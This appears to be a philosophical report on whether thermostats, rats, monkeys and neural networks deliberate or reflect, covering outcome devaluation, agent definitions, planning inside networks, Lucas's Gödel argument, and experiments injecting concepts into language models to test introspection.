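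Psychologists use the same idea with rats, in a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive while the rat is away from the lever, for instance by making the rat ill after it eats some. When they give the lever back, they deliver no food, so the rat cannot learn by tasting it again that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If the rat presses less than rats whose food kept its value, it has apparently combined two things it learned separately: what the lever produces and what that food is now worth.

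Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, a doctoral thesis on how rats plan routes, cites 1981 experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson as evidence that animals are sensitive to devaluation only early in training. After long practice, how much they press the lever no longer depends on the food's value. Johnson adds that this change depends on the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain. So two rats may press the same lever at the same rate, but only the one with less training would stop if the food went bad.

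Passing the test shows that the value of an outcome affects the rat's behaviour, but falls a little short of showing that the rat compared outcomes. The rat may have represented pressing and not pressing side by side, or the thought of the lever may simply have reminded it of the food and therefore the nausea. Hobbes would have counted either process as deliberation if appetite and aversion alternated.

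An experimenter can also change what an action does. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose defining an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if its customers reacted differently and it knew this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as one chosen for the job, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

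In Kenton and colleagues' simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the left nine times out of ten, a mouse that knows this will go left. It should also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice makes it slip the wrong way 75% of the time. In their causal diagram, arrows run from the behaviour of the ice and the placing of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. They identify a decision by looking for such arrows.

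Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems that learn by reinforcement (trial, error and reward). The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but once training ends the policy is fixed and won't adapt.

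The predictive thermostat shows a problem with using this definition as a test for option comparison. The thermostat passes when the price changes. But if the heater starts to cool the house, the thermostat still predicts a discomfort of 0 from preheating, because that prediction is stored in its model. It therefore keeps preheating and makes the house colder every morning. It is still comparing outcomes, but it predicts them wrongly. A person with a false belief about the heater would do the same, and nobody would say that he had failed to deliberate.

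Kenton and colleagues allow for this by requiring that the system be aware of the change. But it is hard to say what would count as informing a thermostat. If an engineer enters the new effects of heating into the predictive thermostat's model, its choice changes at once, but the way it chooses stays the same. The ordinary thermostat has nowhere to enter them, so the engineer would have to rebuild it. That seems a fair way to distinguish informing a device from redesigning it, though the two may be hard to tell apart in a more complicated system.

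A system can also meet the definition without fitting the reading. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse could become aware of a change through repeated trials. A mouse that repeats whatever has lately led to cheese will eventually adapt to new ice, so it meets their definition, but it need not represent any outcome before it moves.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a paper inspired by *Discovering Agents*, criticises it even as an account of agency. It objects that the result depends on how the modeller draws the causal diagram. The method finds an agent in a model of the mouse's situation with separate variables for the decision rule and the other mechanisms, but not in essentially the same model without them. The paper also objects that the method assumes some variables in the diagram already stand for what the agent values, and that it gives a yes-or-no verdict where a measure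 of degree would suit Dennett's view better. This last objection seems right for thermostats, because a yes-or-no verdict would not show that the predictive one adapts to the price and the weather but not to a rewired heater.

### Lookup tables

An engineer who has read the table for the predictive thermostat knows that its choice changes at 1.5 and 2.5 times the normal price. She could build a simpler switch that preheats below the lower price, heats later between the two, and does nothing above the higher one. As long as only the price varies, the switch would behave exactly like the predictive thermostat without predicting anything or comparing outcomes.

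The predictive thermostat and the price switch respond differently to other changes. Suppose the family goes on holiday and the predictive thermostat gets this information from their calendar. Every discomfort figure drops to 0 and the totals become 4, 2 and 0, so the predictive thermostat does nothing, while the price switch heats the empty house. The table below adds the rewired heater and a thermostat that keeps measuring the effects of its own heating.

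| Device | Energy price triples | Family goes away | Heater starts to cool the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | no change | no change | no change |
| Price switch | does nothing | still preheats | still preheats |
| Predictive thermostat with a fixed model | does nothing | does nothing | still preheats |
| Predictive thermostat that measures its effects | does nothing | does nothing | stops preheating after a few cold mornings |

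But the engineer could add an entry for holidays to her switch, and another for faulty heaters. For any finite set of tests, someone who knows them in advance can write down the right response to each. Shannon described the extreme case for chess. A machine could have a "dictionary" listing the correct move for every possible position, and on its turn it would look up the position and play that move. If someone had compiled the entries by working out every variation to the end of the game, the machine would play perfectly without examining any alternatives.

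The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about conversation in 1981. In his thought experiment, programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to some length, such as an hour. Each time the other person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and prints the next line. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers could make them. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

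Block's conclusion seems right about deliberation, even if one doubts it about intelligence. On the option-comparison reading, deliberation is the process of comparing options, and the machine only retrieves the results of that process. Whoever compiled the chess dictionary did compare outcomes, just as the designers of an ordinary thermostat did when they chose its layout. If we include the compilation in our description of the dictionary, there is plenty of deliberation, but it all happened before the game started.

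Shannon estimated the number of chess positions at about 10^43 and for that reason dismissed as unworkable a dictionary listing a move for each one. In practice, then, a device that plays well in positions nobody has seen before can't be relying on a complete table. Its behaviour is good evidence against that explanation but leaves others open. For example, it might have learned general patterns that suggest a good move directly, without predicting what follows. Distinguishing that from deliberation requires examining the device's internal workings.

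### Rats at a junction

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had to choose between two paths. Many cells in this part of the brain, known as place cells, fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. From the cells firing at a given moment, researchers can estimate which location they together represent. The estimate usually matched the rat's actual location. But when a rat paused at a junction, the estimated location moved ahead of it, first down one arm of the maze and then down the other.

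Johnson's thesis describes recordings of 237 cells from three rats in four sessions, two on each of two mazes. On the first maze, a rat had to get through four junctions, and food was always on the same side during a session. After a mistake at the last junction, the rat had to travel more than 3 metres before it could try again. The other maze had a single junction, and a high or low tone on every lap signalled which side would have food. Forward sweeps lasted 0.15 seconds on average and occurred an average of 0.7 times per lap. They went down one arm at a time. They tended to go in the direction the rat was moving, but sometimes they went left while the rat moved right, so they were not simply a by-product of where it was heading.

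The sweeps also changed with practice, consistent with the devaluation results. On the maze where the food stayed on one side, sweeps down the unrewarded arm became rarer as the rats' behaviour became automatic, and the rats spent less time at the junction. On the maze where the correct side changed from lap to lap, the sweeps continued in both directions.

The recordings support the first of the four parts, a set of options, and some of the second, since the cells represented places where the rat might go next. They do not show that the rat evaluated those places or compared them, because Johnson and Redish used place cells to decode location, not how good the rat expected each place to be. They also did not interfere with the sweeps, so the recordings cannot show that the rat's choice depended on them.

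One session fits poorly with the strong interpretation. The rat chose correctly on 93% of 61 laps with the tone, but the recordings show only 0.21 sweeps per lap, so at least 79% of its laps had no detected sweep. Either the rat usually chose without looking ahead in this way, or the method missed many sweeps, which is possible because this session had only 33 recorded cells, the fewest of the four.

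Later recordings do not settle how brain activity representing possible paths is linked to a rat's choice. *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* (Neuroscience News) describes work led by Kenneth Kay in which place cells switched very rapidly and regularly between representing the rat's present path and a possible alternative. The switching became stronger as the rats approached the decision point, but it did not appear to directly control which path they took. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, found a closer link, in which the activity of a group of cells during the last five seconds before a rat entered an arena predicted where it would go. However, this activity could reflect a choice the rat had already made, and a signal for one destination does not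 show that the rat compared several.

### Planning inside neural networks

Researchers can intervene in an artificial neural network much more easily than in a rat's brain. They can overwrite part of the network's internal state while it runs and see whether its output changes.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero contains a network that can suggest a strong move without a search like the one in Shannon's design. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues took tactical positions and replaced parts of the network's internal state with the corresponding parts from a slightly altered position. The network's choice of move was unusually sensitive to changes in what it had stored about the square it would move to on its following turn. So the network apparently used information about a later move to choose the present one. This is look-ahead along a single line of play, but the experiment does not show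 whether the network compared that line with others or whether it also looks ahead in quieter positions.

Thomas Bush and colleagues reported something closer to deliberation in 2025. They studied a network that had learned by trial and error, without a planning procedure designed into it, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares. They found internal states that corresponded to the player's future route and the directions in which it would push the boxes. By editing these states to represent a different route, they could make the network follow it. They also described the network extending its plans and then revising them when there was a problem with a route. This suggests evaluation as well as prediction, but in a puzzle with fixed rules and a small board.

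Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, writes rhyming couplets. Although the model produces one word or word fragment at a time, they found that internal features for possible rhyming words were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed the feature for the most likely word, the model wrote a line that ended in another rhyme. When they inserted a different word, it often wrote a line that led up to that word. The model seems to have several candidates and to make a choice that shapes what follows. It is less clear that it predicted how each line would turn out and preferred the better result.

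In all three networks, changing the representation of a future step changed what the network did now. The rat recordings could not show this. The experiments give weaker evidence that the networks compare outcomes, since a system can aim at one future without weighing it against another. A traveller following a route she planned yesterday represents the next turn, and her steps depend on it, but she may not be considering any alternative today.

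A network can also plan well and still fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. If boxes in Sokoban suddenly moved towards the player instead of away, a network that was no longer being trained would probably keep planning for the old rules, as the predictive thermostat does with the rewired heater. This counts against the network having deliberated only if deliberation requires a model that the system can correct.

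### Habitual action

A woman sets out on a Saturday to visit her sister but, at a familiar crossroads, turns towards her office out of habit. She doesn't picture the two roads or predict where each would take her. The office is closed, so going there is worth nothing to her, but that doesn't affect which way she turns. Like a rat that has pressed the lever for weeks, she fails the option-comparison test because she acts without comparing outcomes.

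This seems correct as a verdict on deliberation, since nobody would say that she deliberated about the turn. It is a problem only for someone who holds that nothing thinks unless it deliberates. Much skilled human activity also happens without comparing possible outcomes. Chess masters play their opening moves from memory, and Shannon remarked that a machine which did so would hardly be cheating. Fluent speech is harder for that view to explain. A speaker in a lively argument rarely considers several versions of a sentence and predicts how listeners will react to each, yet what she says may be new and clever. It seems wrong to say that she was not thinking.

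A defender might say that a habit gets its status from earlier deliberation. The driver compared routes when she started the job, and her turn at the crossroads is the result. But *Discovering Agents* treats an ordinary thermostat the same way, by including the designers who would have built it differently. If this history is enough for the driver, the thermostat qualifies too. The defender can reasonably answer that the driver compared the routes herself, whereas somebody else did the comparing for the thermostat. But that answer doesn't cover the many habits people copy from others without ever comparing the alternatives.

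The capacity version of the criterion does better. The driver can pull over and work out the best way to her sister's house, while an ordinary thermostat can't compare options at all. A predictive thermostat that its owner has set to a fixed schedule is more like the driver, since it still has the machinery for comparing options. But the owner has to switch it back, while the driver may notice the mistake and start comparing on her own.

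Rats seem to do a simple version of this. On both of Johnson's mazes, a correct turn led to the click of a feeder or a confirming tone. After a wrong turn the rat heard nothing, and it often stopped and turned round. Recordings from these moments show the represented location moving forward to the feeder, or back towards the junction and into the other arm.

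## Does a system reflect if it monitors itself?

On the self-monitoring reading, a system reflects only if it tracks something about itself and adjusts its behaviour accordingly, which psychologists call metacognition. A rat that turns back when it hears no click may have noticed only that the feeder stayed silent. To reflect in this sense, it would have to track something like how sure it was of the turn, and act on that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes metacognition as a loop between monitoring and control, in which a system assesses its own uncertainty or progress and uses this to decide whether to check its work, ask for help or stop.

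Self-monitoring has at least three grades. The lowest is measuring one's own output, as a singer does when she plays back a recording and hears that she was flat. The next is representing one's own internal state, as a student does when he realises, before writing anything, that he is unsure of the answer. The highest is revising one's own procedure in light of what one has found. For example, a bookkeeper might notice that he keeps swapping digits and start adding every column twice.

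Simple animals do something close to measuring their own output. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that a singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, and that nearly all animals process signals they produce themselves differently from external signals.

### A thermostat that counts its own switching

The thermostat described earlier switches the heating on below 19.5°C and off above 20.5°C. Suppose an engineer adds a counter and a rule that widens the band between these temperatures by 0.2°C if the thermostat has switched the heating on or off more than six times in an hour. She installs the thermostat in a draughty cabin that warms by 8°C an hour with the heating on and cools by 8°C an hour with it off. The cabin takes w/8 hours to cross a band w degrees wide, so the thermostat switches 8/w times an hour on average.

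| Band | Width | Time between switches | Switches in an hour | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5–20.5°C | 1.0°C | 7.5 minutes | 8 | widens the band |
| 19.4–20.6°C | 1.2°C | 9 minutes | 6 or 7 | widens the band after an hour with 7 |
| 19.3–20.7°C | 1.4°C | 10.5 minutes | 5 or 6 | leaves the band as it is |

The thermostat measures its own output, since the counter records what it has done. It also revises its procedure slightly. At 20.6°C with the heating on, the original thermostat would have switched off, but the retuned one keeps heating. It cannot revise the limit of six or the step of 0.2°C, even if both suit the cabin badly.

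A representation of an internal state is harder to find. The thermostat stores the width of its band and reads that number when it adds 0.2. But the stored number is the setting itself, not a record of the setting, just as a man's liking for tea is not a belief that he likes tea. The engineer could add something more like a belief about the device's own condition. For example, a thermostat with two temperature sensors could store an estimate of how reliable its readings are and switch less readily when the estimate is low. The version with the counter has no such estimate. It measures its output and revises its procedure directly, so a device can reach the highest grade without the middle one.

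If self-monitoring is enough for reflection, the thermostat reflects, because it tracks its own switching and adjusts accordingly. A few hundred logic gates would be enough for the counter and the rule. Anyone who finds this verdict absurd needs a stricter criterion. Two natural requirements to add are that a reflective system be able to take its whole performance into account, not just one number, and that it represent its states as its own.

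### Lucas and the new part

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) allowed that a machine can "consider" its own performance in a manner of speaking. But he held that it cannot take its whole performance into account without becoming a different machine, the old one with a "new part" added. In his view, a conscious being needs no extra part to reflect on itself and criticise its own performance, because "it is already complete".

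The thermostat example seems to support his view. An engineer had to add the counter, and nothing monitors it. She could add a second counter to count how often the first one widens the band, but then nothing would monitor the second.

Lucas based his claim on Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which applies to every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic. Each such system has a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove the formula, so the formula is true. Lucas held that every machine corresponds to a formal system, so every consistent machine that can do arithmetic has a formula that it cannot produce as true but that a person outside the system can see is true. Adding the formula to the machine makes a new machine, which has another such formula. Because the formula concerns the machine's own powers, Lucas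 took the machine's failure to produce it as true as a failure to be self-conscious.

Two decades later, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language that tests the claim about new parts. He described it in his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT and named it 3-Lisp, after the older language Lisp. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. Usually the program has no access to the interpreter that runs it. In 3-Lisp, a program can call a special kind of procedure that runs at the interpreter's level. The procedure receives as data the expression the interpreter was working on, the current values of the variables, and a record of what remains to be done. It can read or alter any of these and then let the interrupted program continue. For example, a program whose search has gone on too long could inspect its list of unfinished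 steps, drop the least promising ones, and continue.

Smith required a causal connection between the self-description and the process, so that changing the description changes what the process does. A user manual stored in the computer's memory also describes the program, but editing the manual would not change how the program runs.

A 3-Lisp program can examine the interpreter from a level above it, examine that level from a higher one, and so on. Smith described an infinite tower of interpreters, which a finite computer can run because it creates a level only when a program needs it. This resembles Lucas's view that conscious beings know things, know that they know them, and so on for as long as anyone asks, without being a series of selves.

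3-Lisp makes all three grades of self-monitoring possible, and a program can move up a level without anyone adding a part. Lucas could reply that Smith built in the ability to move up, and that the whole system still follows fixed rules and so has its own Gödel formula. He gave much the same answer to the idea of a machine that keeps adding its own Gödel formulas. He is right about what such a machine can prove. But he would then be defending the claim that no machine can prove everything about itself, instead of the claim that a machine needs a new part to take its performance into account. The student who realises that he is unsure of his answer does not have to prove anything about the consistency of his mind.

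Lucas also seems to apply different standards of identity to machines and minds. A chess player who studies a game she lost gains new memories and presumably a slightly different brain, yet she is still the same person. If changing any rule makes a new machine, it is unclear why changing a brain does not make a new mind. Lucas held that a conscious being is a unity and that its "parts" are only a metaphor, but this assumes the difference he needed to establish.

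People's knowledge of their own performance is also far from complete. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people failed to notice what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

Most of the published replies to Lucas concern his use of the theorem. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person can conclude only that if the machine is consistent, the formula is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the formula is true, the person must know that the machine is consistent, which may be impossible to establish for anything as complicated as a brain. Rucker (2020) thinks this is still the best counterargument. Lucas answered that people may reasonably assume they are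 consistent, because they withdraw contradictions when they notice them, and that informal arguments for their consistency are legitimate even though they are not proofs. His answer makes the difference between minds and machines depend on informal arguments, and he did not prove that a machine could not produce those too.

In 1962, C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so machines are not alone in having blind spots about themselves. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one, in which case she could not construct her own Gödel formula. In *Satan stultified*, Lucas (2003) accepted Benacerraf's more general point that Gödel's theorem yields no conclusion about minds without philosophical premises.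 One of those premises is that minds can reflect on themselves completely, which the theorem does not support.

### Modest programs and small networks

Self-monitoring may not be much of an achievement if a program can describe and revise itself. The philosopher Georges Rey made this argument about consciousness in his 1983 essay *A Reason for Doubting the Existence of Consciousness*. He reviewed the abilities that others had proposed as marks of consciousness, including having beliefs about one's own beliefs and referring to oneself as "I". A programmer could start with a machine that stores sentences, draws conclusions from them, takes in information through sensors, and acts on stored preferences. She could then let it store sentences about those sentences, such as "I believe that the door is open". Rey thought that a computer of the time could run a modest version of this program, and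 that hardly anyone would call it conscious. He suggested that perhaps nothing is conscious, including people. A less drastic conclusion is that the proposed marks leave something out.

In 2007, the neuroscientists Michael Herzog and Wulfram Gerstner and the philosopher Michael Esfeld made a similar case, which they called the small network argument. They argued that a network of fewer than ten neurons could meet criteria from prominent theories of consciousness. Someone who thinks such a criterion is sufficient must either accept that tiny networks are conscious or say what they lack.

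The same argument applies to reflection. An example made up for this report is a network of four artificial neurons. Neuron A fires faster the more evidence there is of food on the left, and neuron B does the same for the right. Neuron C fires when A and B are about equally active. Neuron D prevents movement while C is firing, which gives more evidence time to arrive. If A fires 30 times a second and B 28 times, C fires and the network waits. If A then rises to 45 and B falls to 12, C stops and the network moves left. C tracks a state of the network itself, and the network changes what it does as a result.

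A defender of the self-monitoring reading can reply that C responds to a near tie between two neurons but does not represent the network as undecided. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the general point that a state is not about another state merely because it varies with it. The reply is plausible, but it leaves open what would make C's activity be about indecision. Dennett's answer for the thermostat was that its states come to be about heat in this room as the thermostat gains more connections, and a similar answer may work here.

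This leads to a second reply, that C lacks integration because it affects only D. A student who realises that he is unsure of an answer can move on to another question, tell a friend afterwards that he guessed, or resolve to revise more next time. The same self-knowledge is available to his planning, speech and memory. Requiring integration excludes the four-neuron network and the self-tuning thermostat without mentioning consciousness. It may not exclude Rey's program, which could use the sentence "I am unsure whether the door is open" as a premise anywhere in its reasoning.

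Small size alone doesn't explain why the network seems not to reflect, though some people would say it does. A million copies side by side would contain four million neurons and reflect no better than one copy. Size seems to matter only because larger systems have room for more connections and richer content. Each time a requirement for reflection is added, someone can look for the smallest network that meets them all. That network will grow as the requirements accumulate, and it may eventually be large enough that claiming it reflects no longer sounds absurd.

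### Monkeys that decline a memory test

Neuron C responds to the network's indecision but apparently doesn't represent it. It is much harder to tell whether an animal is representing its own state or only responding to it. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a test that involved picking it out from several. A correct answer earned a favourite food and a wrong one earned nothing. Monkeys that declined the test always got a less attractive food. On some trials, Hampton made them take the test.

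*Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review of research on animals and humans, reports that the monkeys were more often correct on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. If they had declined at random, they would have done equally well on both. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, they also declined more often after long delays, when their memory was worse. They chose before the test pictures appeared, so they cannot have been reacting to how hard those pictures looked. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* adds that in later experiments monkeys tended to decline when nobody had shown them a picture to remember.

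The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that experiments like this do not require second-order thought. On his account, beliefs and desires vary in strength, and an animal acts on the strongest combination. A monkey with a vivid memory of the picture strongly expects to get its favourite food, so it takes the test. If the memory is faint, the expectation is weak, and the monkey takes the guaranteed food instead. Its choice depends on how strong its memory is, but it has no thought about that memory. For cases in which two motives are nearly equal, Carruthers proposed a mechanism that delays action and leads the animal to look for more information, which is roughly what neurons C and D do.

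The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because they predict the same choices. The more recent *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* reports that six monkeys judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the time of the test. This makes it harder to explain all such results as a reaction to the test, but a memory can also be strong or weak during the delay. Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states.

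Under the self-monitoring reading, the monkeys reflect whichever explanation is right, because the strength of their memory controls what they do. Carruthers's explanation matters only if reflection also requires a second-order state.

### Injecting a concept into a language model

Experimenters can put a chosen memory into a language model and ask whether the model noticed, which they cannot do with a monkey or, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out, with a human participant.

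In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations, the numbers that pass through their layers. He used a method he calls concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations as it processed the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for many other words. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern for a concept to the activations at one layer, from just before the question through the answer. On control trials, he added nothing. The model read the same text on both kinds of trial, so it could not detect the injection from the text.

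Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, and only then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own words. He tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, as well as variants trained to avoid refusals and some base models, which are trained only to predict text.

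Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the most effective layer and injection strength. None of the nine Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. The base models often did, and none of them identified injected thoughts more often than it gave false alarms. With weak injections, models usually noticed nothing. With very strong ones, they talked about the concept instead of reporting a thought about it. After a strong injection of "dust", for instance, one model described a faint speck of dust. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes. They did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

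In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with a word that did not fit, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it sometimes made up a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier activations and not only against the text. The experiment also shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about what happened.

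Lindsey required a model's report of an internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state through an internal route, not through what the model had already written. He also required the report to come from a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from an urge to say "bread". He had only indirect evidence for this last part, which is that an urge to say "bread" does not by itself explain why a model answers "yes" when asked whether there was an unexpected thought. He stressed that the models usually failed, that injection is an unnatural situation for a model, that the mechanisms might be shallow and narrow, and that the models may have invented much of what they added about their "experience". He drew no conclusion about subjective experience.

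### What the models detect

In 2026, several groups repeated the experiment on models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. The table shows detection rates and false alarms. Only for Lindsey's figure did the model also have to name the right concept.

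| Model | Source | Detected injections | False alarms on control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lindsey | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.5% to 41.7% | 42.3% |

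The last row shows why false alarms matter. The base model reports injections four times as often as the finished one, but it reports them just as often when nothing has been injected. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one first appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

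Lederman and Mahowald found that models often noticed an injection without knowing what it was. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then find a concept by other means. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice something and then make up the details. But their control questions give reason for caution. At one of the better settings, Qwen under injection said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of its coherent answers agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a readiness to say yes does not explain the whole effect at that setting. That readiness does explain the whole effect in the small open models that *Introspection Fine-Tuning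 (IFT)* (2026) covers.

Singh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials that made the state unusual through text alone, by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported injected thoughts on these trials. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they failed to distinguish text manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that these models may be detecting irregularity in general, but not that they cannot introspect. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

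This objection is effective against the claim that models recognise tampering, but less effective against the claim that they monitor their own states. A woman with a tune stuck in her head may not know whether she heard it in a shop or it just came to her, but she has still noticed something about her own mind. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not know where its states came from. More fundamentally, they argue that even a perfect score would not show that a model monitors itself. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could detect many injections without representing anything as a state of its own. They compare what the rule lacks to reflection in programming languages. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

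Researchers can look for such a description inside the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces detection to two stages. Some features, the "gates", push the model towards answering no by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. This is much more than a single threshold, but it is still more like an alarm than a description of a thought.

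Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, set a harder task. They injected a concept at one of ten marked places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three smaller models to name the place or answer "none". Guessing among the ten places would be right 10% of the time. The models averaged 44% to 66% on concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well in earlier trials. On trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 63% to 89% of the time on average. One small group of components affected whether a model reported a place, and another affected which place it reported. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention to a different place, the models most often named that one instead.

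Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be introspection, provided that the report depends on the internal change and does not merely translate it into words. Saying where the change occurred makes the report more specific than an alarm, but doesn't show that the system has thoughts about its own states. A building's fire panel shows which room the smoke is in, and nobody believes it has thoughts about its sensors.

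A more convincing task would require the model to do more with its internal states than translate one of them into an answer. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which trains models to report internal features, acknowledges that the models' reports are so far direct translations. It suggests asking a model to compare two of its internal features, or to make its behaviour depend on how active one of them is. The second task would also test the control half of the loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* finds a gap there, since a model may represent information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it.

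## Can all thinking depend on prior reflection?

A system can check itself well or badly. A student who realises he is unsure of his answer might reread the one doubtful line of his working, or spend ten minutes on a line that was obviously right. If his answer needed reflection before it counted as thinking, his choice of what to check would seem to need it too, and so on. The act version of the reflection criterion, which requires an act of reflection for every thought, may therefore require an endless series of such acts.

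### Ryle and the intellectualist legend

Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave the best-known version of this argument. He attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that doing something intelligently always means doing two things: considering a suitable rule or proposition, and then acting on it. On this view, a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks, and a chess player runs through the relevant rules and maxims before he moves. A man who swims out to save someone from drowning must first listen to a moral command. Ryle's objection runs roughly like this:

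1. An act is intelligent only if an earlier, intelligent act of considering what to do guides it.
2. Considering what to do is itself an act, which people perform intelligently or stupidly.
3. So intelligent considering needs an earlier act of intelligent considering, which needs another, without end.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of acts before doing anything.
5. So nobody ever does anything intelligently.

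Ryle rejected the legend's requirement of prior consideration because the argument's conclusion is false and its other premise, that people can consider things stupidly, is hard to deny.

Ryle pointed to two places where considering itself takes intelligence. The first is in choosing what to consider. The swimmer could have called to mind a recipe or a rule of logic, which would have been silly. The second is in applying a general rule to a particular case. Ryle said that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by accepting the principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. A recipe may likewise tell the chef to fry the onions until they are soft, but he still has to recognise soft onions. If the recipe adds that soft onions give way under a spoon, he has to judge how much they should give.

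Ryle also objected more simply that people do many things intelligently without being able to state any rules for them. A witty woman cannot say how she makes up her jokes, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. A defender of the legend could reply that the woman considers her rules too quickly to notice. That reply works less well against the regress, because considering rules faster does not remove the need for further considering.

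Ryle replaced the legend with an account of intelligent action as it happens. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks perfectly, but we don't call either intelligent. A skilful person is also ready to notice and correct mistakes, repeat what worked, and learn from other people. When she thinks about what she is doing, she is doing "one thing and not two". This standard is still quite demanding and is close to the self-monitoring reading of reflection, but it requires a readiness rather than a separate act beforehand. The thermostat that widens its own temperature band has that readiness to a very small degree.

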